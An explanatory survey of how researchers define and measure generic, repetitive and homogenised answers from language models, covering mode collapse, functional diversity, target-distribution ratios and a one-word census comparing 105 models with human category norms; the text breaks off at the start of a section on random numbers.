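# Generic and Homogenised Answers from Language Models: Definition, Detection and Measurement

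## What counts as a generic answer

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a reputation for giving generic answers, a description that covers several complaints. One model may give the same answer every time someone asks the same question. Models from rival companies may give the same answer as one another. A reply may follow a pattern so familiar that readers recognise it before they reach the content, or it may offer advice so broad that it would suit anybody. Researchers measure these problems with different methods, and a method designed for one can easily miss another.

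Three ordinary requests help distinguish the complaints about generic answers: the capital of Australia, the name of a tree, and advice on comforting a grieving friend.

The question about Australia's capital has one right answer. A model should answer "Canberra" every time, even though this means repeating itself and matching every other competent model. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) uses the capital of France to make the same point, that variation is an error when a question has a canonical answer. "Canberra" is also a specific answer, since it would be wrong for any other country.

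A request to name a tree has hundreds of acceptable answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put this request to 105 models and got "oak" nearly every time. Any single "oak" is a fine answer, so the repetition is noticeable only when you compare many answers.

Advice about grief can look generic even without other answers to compare it with. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reproduces a model's suggestions for comforting a friend whose pet has died: let the friend express emotions, offer practical help, share your own experience, be patient, and avoid clichés. With a few words changed, the same list would apply to a friend whose parent had died, and the comment printed beneath it criticises its lack of specificity. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reproduces a more specific reply, by Claude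 Opus 4.5 to a father mourning a son. It responds to details that mostly would not fit another mourner: the name the parents had already picked, the three months since the loss, and the father's sense that everyone sees him only as his partner's support.

### Four properties that come apart

Within-model repetition means that one model gives similar answers when asked the same question many times. Between-model homogeneity means that different models give similar answers to the same question. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew this distinction in *Artificial Hivemind*, calling the two effects "intra-model repetition" and "inter-model homogeneity". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, have since disputed how much of either effect the original measurements establish, but the distinction does not depend on the size of the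 effects.

The term "generic answer" is most useful for an answer that would serve many other cases, askers or subjects about as well as the one in question. Text is formulaic if it reuses fixed wording, sentence patterns or an order of rhetorical moves, whatever its content.

It is easy to find a model that repeats its own answer but differs from other models. In Parikh's census, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked for a cheese, while other models usually answered "cheddar". Someone who used only Claude Fable 5 would see no variety, even though its answer was unusual among the models.

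Formulaic text can be quite specific. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, labelled the moves in replies to people seeking support on Reddit, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing what the person wrote or giving advice. Model replies usually opened by paraphrasing and validating, then alternated advice and information with more paraphrase and reassurance. In the first of two studies, this template matched 83 to 90% of the replies from three models, against 40% of those from human writers. But at least 97% of the model replies paraphrased what the person had written, so they included content specific to that person even though the order of moves was stock. Raters also found the model replies more empathic than the human ones.

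In the opposite case, the wording varies but the content stays empty. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) saw this in an early study of chatbots, *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, when they tried adding a standard technique for making outputs differ from one another. The technique produced "I haven't a clue" in place of "I don't know", which a tool that counts repeated phrases would register as an improvement.

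Researchers can test whether content fits any case by swapping the cases. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this with models' descriptions of themselves. They measured behaviour on nine evaluations, for example how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, and asked each model to predict its own rates. Even when the model saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated about as well, at 0.28. Swapping the models showed that a model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour.

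A swap test of this kind requires checking first whether the cases differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation on the capability evaluation was particular to a model, so a description that fits every model is not a failing there. The share reached about 97% on evaluations of whether agents keep to a policy. On those evaluations, questions about the model itself scored higher than questions about agents in general (0.11 and 0.22 against −0.09 and 0.02), but other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its own did. This suggests that the models' answers mostly left out what was particular to each model.

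### From probabilities to answers

A language model does not hold one stored answer to each question. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying along the answer gives the probability of the whole:

p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × p(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

So each question corresponds to a distribution over answers. Sampling means drawing an answer from that distribution, which is why the same question can get different replies.

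Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probability distribution before the software draws a token. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives oak 90%, maple 8% and pine 2%. At temperature 1, these probabilities don't change. At temperature 2, they become about 69%, 21% and 10%, while at temperature 0.5, oak rises to more than 99%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%.

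Repetition and homogeneity constrain each other when both are measured as the probability that two answers match. Let pᵢ be the probability that one model gives answer i, and qᵢ the probability that another does. Two answers from the first model match with probability Σpᵢ², and one answer from each model with probability Σpᵢqᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the match rate between the models cannot exceed √(Σpᵢ² × Σqᵢ²), the geometric mean of the match rates within each model. Two models therefore cannot agree very often unless at least one of them also repeats itself very often. Models that rarely agree can still draw on the same set of answers. If each picks evenly among the same twenty trees, any two answers match only one time in twenty, but consulting both models gives no more variety than consulting one.

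Training determines how probable each answer is. A base model has learned only to predict text, from a very large collection of it, and may continue "Name a tree" with more quiz questions as readily as with an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, people rate or compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot score every answer the model produces during this training, so developers commonly use the raters' choices to train a reward model that can score any answer. Other methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

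A model judge, which is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, does a similar job with less preparation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies how much rewording the instructions changes the verdicts. One of its prompts contains a conversation and a reply, and the judge must answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether the reply is "specific to this particular context rather than being generic". The prompt does not define "generic", so the judge has to interpret the word.

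### Dull replies, mode collapse and slop

Complaints about generic answers predate large language models. In 2015 Li and colleagues trained a neural network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and looked at its most probable replies. The top reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know." Usable answers such as "My name is Robert" and "Twenty-five" ranked much lower. This was partly because "I don't know" was common in the training data, appearing in about 0.45% of sentences, while each more informative reply was rare.

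These systems looked generic because they gave one reply to many questions. The next well-known complaint was that a model gave nearly the same reply when asked one question many times. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, November 2022) compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model kept replying, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. It gave almost the same reply to "Are AIs real?" When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. Janus borrowed the term "mode collapse" from research on image-generating networks, where it describes a network that produces only a few kinds of picture.

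Raising the temperature did not undo it. At 1.4 the text changed little, and at 1.9 it became incoherent. The tuned model often gave a single token more than 99% of the probability, leaving sensible alternatives hardly more likely than nonsensical ones. A higher temperature makes both more likely, but most of the added probability goes to nonsensical tokens because there are far more of them.

Janus had blamed RLHF, but added a correction at the top of the post after learning that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with it. OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had given top marks. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports more collapse in this model than under RLHF. Preference-based training may still contribute to collapse, however. Janus also reproduces summaries from an OpenAI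 model that had been optimised too hard against a reward model, and they all share one template, including misspellings such as "postponees".

The term has since widened. *Mode collapse*, a later reference page, applies it to any loss of diversity or creativity after post-training, in pictures as well as text, and connects it with "AI slop", the popular term for AI-made content that people perceive as effortless and mass-produced. "Slop" spread in 2024 and became a dictionary word of the year in 2025. It has no agreed formal definition, though scholars have proposed typical features. It is a poor synonym for "generic", because a bizarre picture that resembles nothing else can also be slop.

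Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, and rare content disappears first. It differs from mode collapse, which can occur in a single model that has never seen machine-written text. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports a study in which generative systems, running autonomously and repeatedly without retraining, produced compressed and generic content. Narrow output may well contribute to model collapse later if it ends up in the next training set, but it can arise without model collapse.

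### Two definitions

Published definitions of the problem differ in what they compare. One line stresses commonplaces, the family of clichés and truisms. Li and colleagues describe "safe, commonplace responses" that come up regardless of the input, and *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) adds a handy way to recognise them: "I don't know" can answer almost anything, so a reader who sees only the reply cannot guess the question. Li and colleagues turned this intuition into a score, the logarithm of how much likelier a reply becomes once the question is known:

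score = log p(reply | question) − log p(reply)

In an invented example, "I don't know" has a probability of 1 in 100 both after "what is your name?" and after questions in general, so it scores zero. "My name is Robert" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after that question and 1 in 1,000,000 in general, so it scores about 10 bits, using base-2 logarithms. In practice, the second term is weighted. Penalising common replies also penalised fluent ones, so the model produced some ungrammatical sentences. Applying the penalty only to the first few words reduced this problem.

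The score depends heavily on what "in general" covers. "Oak" and "Canberra" both score as specific, since hardly any other question calls for them. Stock advice about grief also scores as specific when compared with replies on every subject, but its score drops towards zero when compared with replies to other bereaved people. An answer is always generic relative to some set of alternatives, and for personal advice the relevant set is replies to other people with the same kind of trouble.

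Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, define homogenisation as a change across a population. People differ in how they write, reason and see the world, and those differences shrink when they write with the same model. Part of their evidence comes from studies in which language models polished people's writing, including Reddit posts and personal essays. The author's age, gender, personality or politics was harder to predict from the polished text.

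An essay can be generic by this definition but not by Li and colleagues'. After polishing, it may still tell a story that only one person could tell, but in a style that no longer gives any hint of who that person is. A truism is generic even if the model has only one user, and it can be detected by testing a single reply on a set of other cases. To detect the loss that Sourati and colleagues describe, researchers need many writers and some record of how they would have written without the model.

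## When giving the same answer is right and when it is a fault

Whether similar or even identical answers are a fault depends on the question. A model should give the same answer whenever it is asked for the capital of Australia, but it should not tell everyone the same joke. Researchers therefore need a standard for how much repetition is too much, and they have used two. They can count the answers that differ in a way users would care about, or they can specify how often each answer should come up and compare the model's answers with those frequencies.

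### Which differences matter for which task

Functional diversity means differences between answers that a user would find meaningful for the task. Earlier studies mostly relied on intuition to decide which differences were meaningful. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight categories and state which kind of difference is meaningful in each.

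| Kind of task | Example prompt | Difference that counts |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice. | Another outcome |
| Problem with one checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method with the same result |
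| Open-ended problem or design | Design a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption. | Another solution or method |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Other creative elements, such as plot, genre or tone |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view |

The first two prompts are nearly the same, but a change of answer is an error for one and welcome for the other. The categories overlap. Practical guidance, for example, can count as either problem-solving or advice.

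To measure functional diversity, Jain and colleagues give a model judge the prompt, two answers and the definition for that category. The judge decides whether a user who had seen one answer would find the other redundant. After judging every pair, the researchers link the equivalent answers and count the separate groups, so five answers can score from one to five. Linking can understate variety because, if the judge matches story A with B and B with C, all three count as one story even if A and C have little in common.

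Jain and colleagues checked the definitions in a small user study. Twenty-two annotators labelled 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as "same" or "different". Half the annotators were told only to consider whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different, and the other half also saw the definition for the category. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90, so the definitions mostly match the judgements people make without them. Three model judges using the definitions correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the group that had not seen them. A distance based on embedding similarity correlated with that group at 0.78, and a measure of shared vocabulary at 0.63.

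These correlations probably overstate how well the method works. Two thirds of the pairs came from prompts that asked GPT-4o for exactly the kind of difference the definition describes, which would make many pairs easy to label. The study also left out mathematics, because several annotators could not follow the solutions. Results were weakest for creative writing, where complaints about sameness are common. Annotators without the definitions agreed with one another on only 74% of labels there, and the two groups' majority labels correlated at 0.61.

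Using this measure, Jain and colleagues compared five answers to each of 344 prompts. At temperature 1, GPT-4o varied too much on questions with one correct answer, giving an average of 2.11 different answers. Most of these questions came from a test designed to be hard for leading models. At the same setting, it varied too little on requests for advice, giving an average of only 1.19 different views.

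Instructions that named the kind of difference wanted reduced both problems. When told that a question had a single correct answer, GPT-4o gave one answer consistently, though its accuracy on the hard factual questions did not improve. When asked to change elements such as genre and point of view, Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, produced 4.62 distinct pieces of creative writing out of five, up from 1.47.

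### Does variety cost quality?

Researchers often describe a trade-off between diversity and quality. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a large one for Meta's Llama-3 on prompts from real conversations. The base model's answers fell into 3.15 times as many clusters as the post-trained model's, but the post-trained model's answers got 5.95 times the score from a reward model. The ratio of reward scores is hard to interpret because such scores usually have no natural zero.

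The size of the trade-off also depends on what counts as diversity. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) tries to control the trade-off by merging versions of a model from before and after post-training. It also cites a study in which the outputs of post-trained models had more varied vocabulary than those of their base models but varied less in meaning.

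Jain and colleagues argue that the trade-off between diversity and quality may come from measuring both badly. Counting shared words treats a reworded answer as a new one, and a reward model scores a poem and a proof the same way. They replaced the word count with functional diversity, and the reward model with a checklist. For each prompt, a model judge wrote up to five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer should contain, then graded answers from 1 to 5. They call the remaining trade-off for GPT-4o "negligible" when averaged over the tasks where variety is welcome.

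Their scores for separate tasks do not fully support that. When GPT-4o wrote five deliberately different answers in one go, its average grade changed as follows:

| Task | Ordinary sampling | Five different answers in one go | Different answers one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design problems | 4.66 | 3.66 | 4.26 |
| Encyclopedia questions | 4.41 | 3.39 | 4.00 |
| Creative writing | 4.78 | 4.45 | 4.63 |
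| Advice or opinions | 4.78 | 4.12 | 4.13 |

A loss of one point on a five-point scale is large enough to matter. Some of it may be due to length, because the five answers had to share the 1,024 tokens otherwise available to one. Asking for the answers one at a time avoided this and reduced the loss on most tasks, but it also produced less variety. The loss was smallest in creative writing, probably because good alternatives are easier to find for a riddle than for an explanation of why Newton is famous.

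### A target distribution as the standard

Counting different answers ignores how often each one comes up. A model that answers "heads" 99 times and "tails" once has given both possible results of a coin flip, but it has not simulated a fair coin. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates covering the valid answers from matching a target distribution, which sets the share each answer should have. It measures coverage by drawing 100 answers and counting the distinct valid ones.

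Some prompts specify how often each answer should appear. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) uses the instruction to flip a fair coin, where neither answer can be wrong and only the frequencies over many attempts can be judged. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a coin flip 200 times, and it answered "heads" in 85% of cases. With a target of 70% A and 30% B, it answered A in every call, although it gave the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply.

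Under this standard, mode collapse means that a model's outputs are more similar to one another than samples from the target are. The opposite fault, too much variety, is over-dispersion. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure both with a ratio of match rates. If the target gives answer i the probability pᵢ and the model gives it qᵢ, then

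R = Σqᵢ² / Σpᵢ²

The ratio R is the chance that two of the model's answers match, divided by the chance that two samples from the target match. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion. At R = 2, the model's answers match as often as if it had half as many equally likely answers to choose from as the target.

A model that misses its target can err in either direction. Write the model's error on each answer as bᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ. Then

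Σqᵢ² = Σpᵢ² + Σbᵢ² + 2Σpᵢbᵢ

The middle term always adds to the match rate, but the last term can subtract from it when the model gives too little probability to the target's most popular answers. For a fair coin the last term is zero, so any error makes the model's answers too alike. But if 90% of a group prefers tea to coffee and the model answers "tea" only half the time, the model's match rate is 0.50 and the group's is 0.82, so R is about 0.61.

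### Models that vary too much

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small post-trained models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. In one experiment, each model answered 473 questions from three opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the listed options with how often two real respondents from that group agreed.

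In another experiment, each model wrote 32 programs for each of up to 2,647 programming problems. The target was the set of programs that people had submitted and an automatic checker had accepted. Exact matches between whole programs are rare, so the researchers replaced the match rate with average structural similarity, based on how many edits turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. These are the median ratios before any fine-tuning:

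| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.74 |

Three of the models were clearly too uniform on the surveys, and both Qwen models were too varied on the programs.

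The evidence for over-dispersion is weaker than the evidence for collapse. The comparison kept only programs that were valid Python, which were 43% of the smaller Qwen model's programs and 13.5% of the larger one's. The larger model also reasoned before answering by default, while the smaller one did not. The human programs had all passed the checker, but the models' programs did not have to, so some of the models' extra variety may be different ways to get the problem wrong.

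Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every median ratio was within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples could make the ratio worse. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5 2B went from 0.99 to as high as 2.22 before recovering. Fine-tuning also moved all four medians closer to 1 on the programs, some from above and some from below.

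This agrees with their proof that the gap between the two match rates cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts samples from the target than the target's own probabilities would. A model that learns the target well enough must therefore have the right amount of variety. In a third experiment, they used artificial languages whose true probabilities were known and fitted 100 small models at each of 100 training-set sizes. Models trained from scratch on the least data were too varied, while most of those with more data were too uniform.

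A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give answers in the wrong proportions. If 70% of a group says yes and the model says yes 30% of the time, both match rates are 0.58, so the ratio is 1. Qwen3.5 2B had an almost perfect ratio on the surveys, but on a typical question it put at least 32% of its probability on the wrong options.

### One split, three verdicts

Whether giving the same answer counts as a fault can depend heavily on the standard used, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers each of three prompts ten times, and for each prompt nine answers agree and one differs. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 36 match, so the match rate is 0.80 for each prompt.

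| Prompt | Ten answers | Functionally different answers | Match rate of the target | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair coin. | Nine heads, one tails | 2 of a possible 2 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | Nine say 9, one says 10 | 2 methods | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| Write a story about a lighthouse. | Nine storm rescues, one comedy about a gull | 2 of a possible 10 | 0.10 | 8 |

The coin example gets the maximum score for functional diversity because both outcomes appear. One outcome still appears too often relative to the target, although a fair coin would produce a split at least this lopsided about 2% of the time.

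Suppose that seven of the ten answers to the mathematics problem use prime factors and three list pairs of factors, and that one of those three counts 14 twice and gets 10. Functional diversity counts two methods and does not penalise the mistake, because the measure assumes the result is correct. The target puts all its probability on 9, so the ratio correctly shows one answer too many. But the ratio would be a perfect 1 if all ten answers were 10, so accuracy needs a separate check.

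For the story, functional diversity is low whatever the target, but the ratio depends on the target. The ratio of 8 assumes a target set of human stories in which two plots match 10% of the time. If the target were the entries to a contest for sea-rescue stories, where plots match 80% of the time, the ratio for the same ten stories would be 1. A coin or an opinion poll has an obvious target, but somebody has to choose one for a story. Human writing is a common choice, though people also repeat one another.

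### Is variation a property of the model?

Dhingra argues that researchers should treat variation as dependent on a task's aims, not as a fixed trait of a model. Of the four aims Dhingra distinguishes, factual accuracy and safety generally call for uniform answers, while usefulness to the user and fair representation of different groups generally call for variety.

One question can involve several of these aims. In Dhingra's example, a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should give the same facts about drug interactions and avoid dangerous doses, but it should also offer a range of treatments. A single similarity score would not separate agreement on safety from agreement on treatments. It would also miss variety within an answer, since a model could list the same six treatments every time and still give each user a choice.

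The argument is convincing about whether variation is good or bad, but less convincing about how much variation a model produces. In the table of ratios from Skobelev and colleagues, the four models rank in the same order in every column, from Gemma 3 4B, the most uniform, to Qwen3.5 2B, the most varied. The sample is only four small models, and the figures for programs have the problems described above. Still, the pattern suggests that a model can have a general tendency towards uniform answers, which helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

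A gain for one aim can harm another, which may be partly because training for one purpose changes the model people use for everything else. Dhingra collects examples from earlier research. Reward models trained for safety have penalised African American English, which pushes assistants towards standard dialect. In medicine, leaving out a patient's age and race can avoid stereotypes but make a diagnosis less accurate. Methods that suppress uncertainty to make a model more factual can also make its creative writing less varied.

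The last of these drawbacks may be avoidable. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) found that some methods of reducing hallucination (the invention of false facts) raised divergent creativity (the ability to come up with many different ideas), while others lowered it. Convergent creativity (the ability to work towards one good solution) hardly changed. The paper's starting hypothesis was that reducing hallucination would generally suppress creativity.

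## Measuring convergence with one-word answers

Repetition and agreement are easiest to measure when each answer is a single word. Two answers then either match or differ, with no need to judge how similar they are, as there would be with stories. Parikh's census of 105 models relies on one-word answers.

### How the census works

Parikh wrote 96 prompts in the style of "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Nearly all specify a category, such as cheeses or philosophers, but one is just "Pick a word." Parikh sent each model each prompt eight times, each in a new conversation and at a requested temperature of 1. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to the companies hosting the models. Some models became unavailable on the service before the census ended, but Parikh collected 78,348 valid answers.

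A program then standardises the answers. It converts them to lowercase, removes punctuation and keeps only the last word of each reply, so "A common color is blue." becomes "blue". It also merges singulars with plurals, and variants such as "T-rex" with "tyrannosaurus". After these steps, two answers count as the same only if they match exactly.

To score a model, Parikh pools the answers of all the other models to the same prompt and calculates how unexpected the model's own answers are given that pool. The scored model's answers stay out of the pool because they would otherwise make themselves look more expected. The surprisal of an answer, in bits, is

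surprisal = −log₂[(n + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n is the number of times the answer occurs in the pool, N is the number of answers in the pool, and V is the number of distinct words in the pool and the scored model's answers combined. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have zero probability and infinite surprisal.

Suppose a model answers "oak" seven times and "baobab" once. The other 104 models give 832 answers, of which 790 are "oak", 20 are "maple" and none are "baobab". The 105 models give 12 distinct words in all.

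| Answer | Times in the pool | Smoothed probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 790 | 791/844 | 0.09 bits |
| Maple | 20 | 21/844 | 5.33 bits |
| Baobab | 0 | 1/844 | 9.72 bits |

The model's average for trees is 1.30 bits, nearly all of it from its one answer of "baobab". Its overall score is the average over all its answers in all categories. A score one bit higher means its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models.

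The score does not distinguish an original answer from a wrong one. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had the most answers that no other model gave. Parikh checked 22 of them and found that 15 were valid, such as "pectolite", a mineral. Most of the other seven were in the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

### How strongly the models agree

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of all answers. "Sahara" made up 99% of the answers for deserts, "hammer" 95% for tools and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. Agreement was weaker in categories where no example stands out, such as virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23%. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%.

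The most striking result came from the prompt "Pick a word". The models answered "serendipity" 372 times, or 46% of the time. The second most common answer, "apple", appeared 44 times.

Models that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the same alternative. "Tesla" made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Someone who asks several assistants in order to get a range of answers may therefore get only two.

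Asking for something unusual increased variety a little. In an earlier version of the census, 44 models named only 4 different fruits when asked for a fruit and 12 when asked for an unusual one. But 44% of the answers to the second request were durian and 34% were rambutan, so asking for an unusual fruit mostly replaced one set of common answers with another.

Scores for individual models ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. The second-highest score was 3.68. Models from the leading US labs averaged 1.54 and those from Chinese labs 1.59, while models tuned by hobbyists or tuned to play a persona averaged 2.50. Small differences in rank mean little because the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap. The broad order is more reliable. When Parikh split the categories into random halves, the rankings from the two halves had a median correlation of 0.87.

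### Could something simpler explain the agreement?

In most categories, models don't simply give the most common word that fits. Parikh tested this with a database of word frequencies and found that the modal answer was the most frequent word among the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal answers would have averaged 12% of answers instead of 63%. Frequency does somewhat affect which other answers appear, since more common words tended to be given more often within a category.

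The 87 models from major labs agreed slightly more than the full set, so small or eccentric models do not explain the agreement either. "Serendipity" made up 49% of the words picked by the major-lab models and 28% of those picked by the other 18.

The one-word limit could have forced models towards stock examples, so Parikh repeated the prompts without it and counted the first answer each reply committed to. "Oak" still made up 95% of answers to its prompt, and "apple" 84%. Removing the limit had more effect on names, with the most common painter changing from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh. It also affected the ranking of models, since scores with and without the limit correlated at only 0.58. The agreement across models is therefore better established than any one model's rank.

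Many recent models reason through a problem in writing before they answer, and some let users turn this off. Parikh compared the two settings on 25 such models. They averaged 1.54 bits with their default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers by default. The main census used the defaults, so its scores reflect the models as people usually encounter them, but part of the conformity comes from a setting that users can change.

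### Stable favourites and wide sampling

A model can get a high score by having unusual favourites, or by drawing from so many answers that it often gives a rare one. In the census, for example, Claude Fable 5 answered "mango" all eight times it was asked for a fruit, while WizardLM-2 gave about four different answers to a typical prompt.

Setting the temperature to 0 should separate the two by removing the variation. Parikh requested this for all 105 models, but 47 of them varied about as much as before, apparently because their providers ignore the setting. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Among the models that the setting affected, WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score in the rerun. Phi-4 fell from 5.30 to 3.32 but still ranked first, so its most likely answers are unusual too.

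Parikh's alternative works without control of the temperature. It scores only the answer that a model gave most often in each category.

| Model | Score on all answers | Average distinct answers in eight | Score on the most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 3.10 | 3.4 | 1.98 |
| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 | 4.0 | 1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 1.6 | 1.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.19 | 1.4 | 1.08 |

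The first two models look far more original than Claude Fable 5 on the ordinary score, but most of their lead disappears on this measure. Even this measure probably overstates their originality. Eight samples are too few to identify the most likely answer of a model whose answers vary widely, which would explain why WizardLM-2 scores 1.95 on this measure but only 0.94 at temperature 0.

Of the two kinds of originality, only wide sampling gives users variety, and they would mostly lose it if a provider lowered the temperature.

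### Are newer models more alike?

In several model families, later releases gave more conventional answers. Scores fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Claude scores fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, but the decline then partly reversed. Fable 5 scored 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, although Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored lower, at 1.30 and 1.35.

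Across six major families, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, but this figure mixes expensive flagship models with small, cheap ones. When Parikh compared similar models, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which chance could easily produce. Excluding Claude made it −0.40, but Parikh chose that exclusion after seeing the data. The evidence supports a decline in surprisal for GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, but not for language models in general.

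A pool of recent models could make old models look unusual only because typical answers had changed. Parikh checked this by weighting three release periods equally in the pool, and the ranking hardly changed. The answers were also stable over the three months between the earlier version of the census and this one, differing about as much as two random halves of the same data.

### Comparison with people

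Psychologists have asked people to name members of categories since the 1950s and published the answers as category norms. Parikh compared models' answers in 20 categories with norms that Van Overschelde and colleagues collected from US undergraduates and published in 2004, using only the first answer each person gave. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's, and models agreed with each other more than people did in 18 of the 20 categories. Models named "oak" as a tree 95% of the time, compared with 31% for people. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but models gave it in 3 of 828 answers.

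People agreed much more than models did when naming a country. Two thirds of the undergraduates named the United States, which models named only twice in 820 answers. People can also converge when they have something in common, such as where they live.

The human and model procedures differed. *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* (Banks and Connell, 2022) reports that the 2004 study had 633 to 710 participants per category. Participants typed as many examples as they could in 30 seconds, so their first answer was the start of a list, whereas a model had to choose one word. Each model also contributed up to eight answers, and each person only one. Models still converged more than people when each model had a single vote. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the most common answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's, and the effective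 number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect the answers. When Parikh asked for "a gemstone", 30% of the answers were "diamond". With the human study's wording, "a precious stone", 88% were. Parikh used the human study's wording for the six categories where it differed, but only with the 44 models from the earlier census. Both wordings are reasonable, so the figure for any single category is less reliable than the average.

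The human data are also more than twenty years old, and answers can change. Banks and Connell report that the dances Americans named most often were the waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot in 1969, and ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop in 2004, while the top four colours stayed the same. *Category norms with a cross-sectional sample of adults in the United States* (2021) reports moderate stability across age groups and relative to earlier norms for many categories, but not all. *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing* (Zheng, Brady and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,011 adults with a sample from the 1980s. The correlation between the two samples in how often people named each item was above 0.95 for precious stones but only 0.49 for clothing.

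These studies track which answers people give but don't measure how strongly people agree on the first one. New norms might well change how often models and people share a top answer, which happened in 5 of the 14 categories with complete data. But the difference in concentration would disappear only if people today agreed almost twice as strongly as the undergraduates did. Parikh expects a more varied population to agree less strongly.

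### When the prompt sets the odds

Unlike a tree, a random number from 1 to 100 has an obvious target, since each number should appear about 1% of the time.

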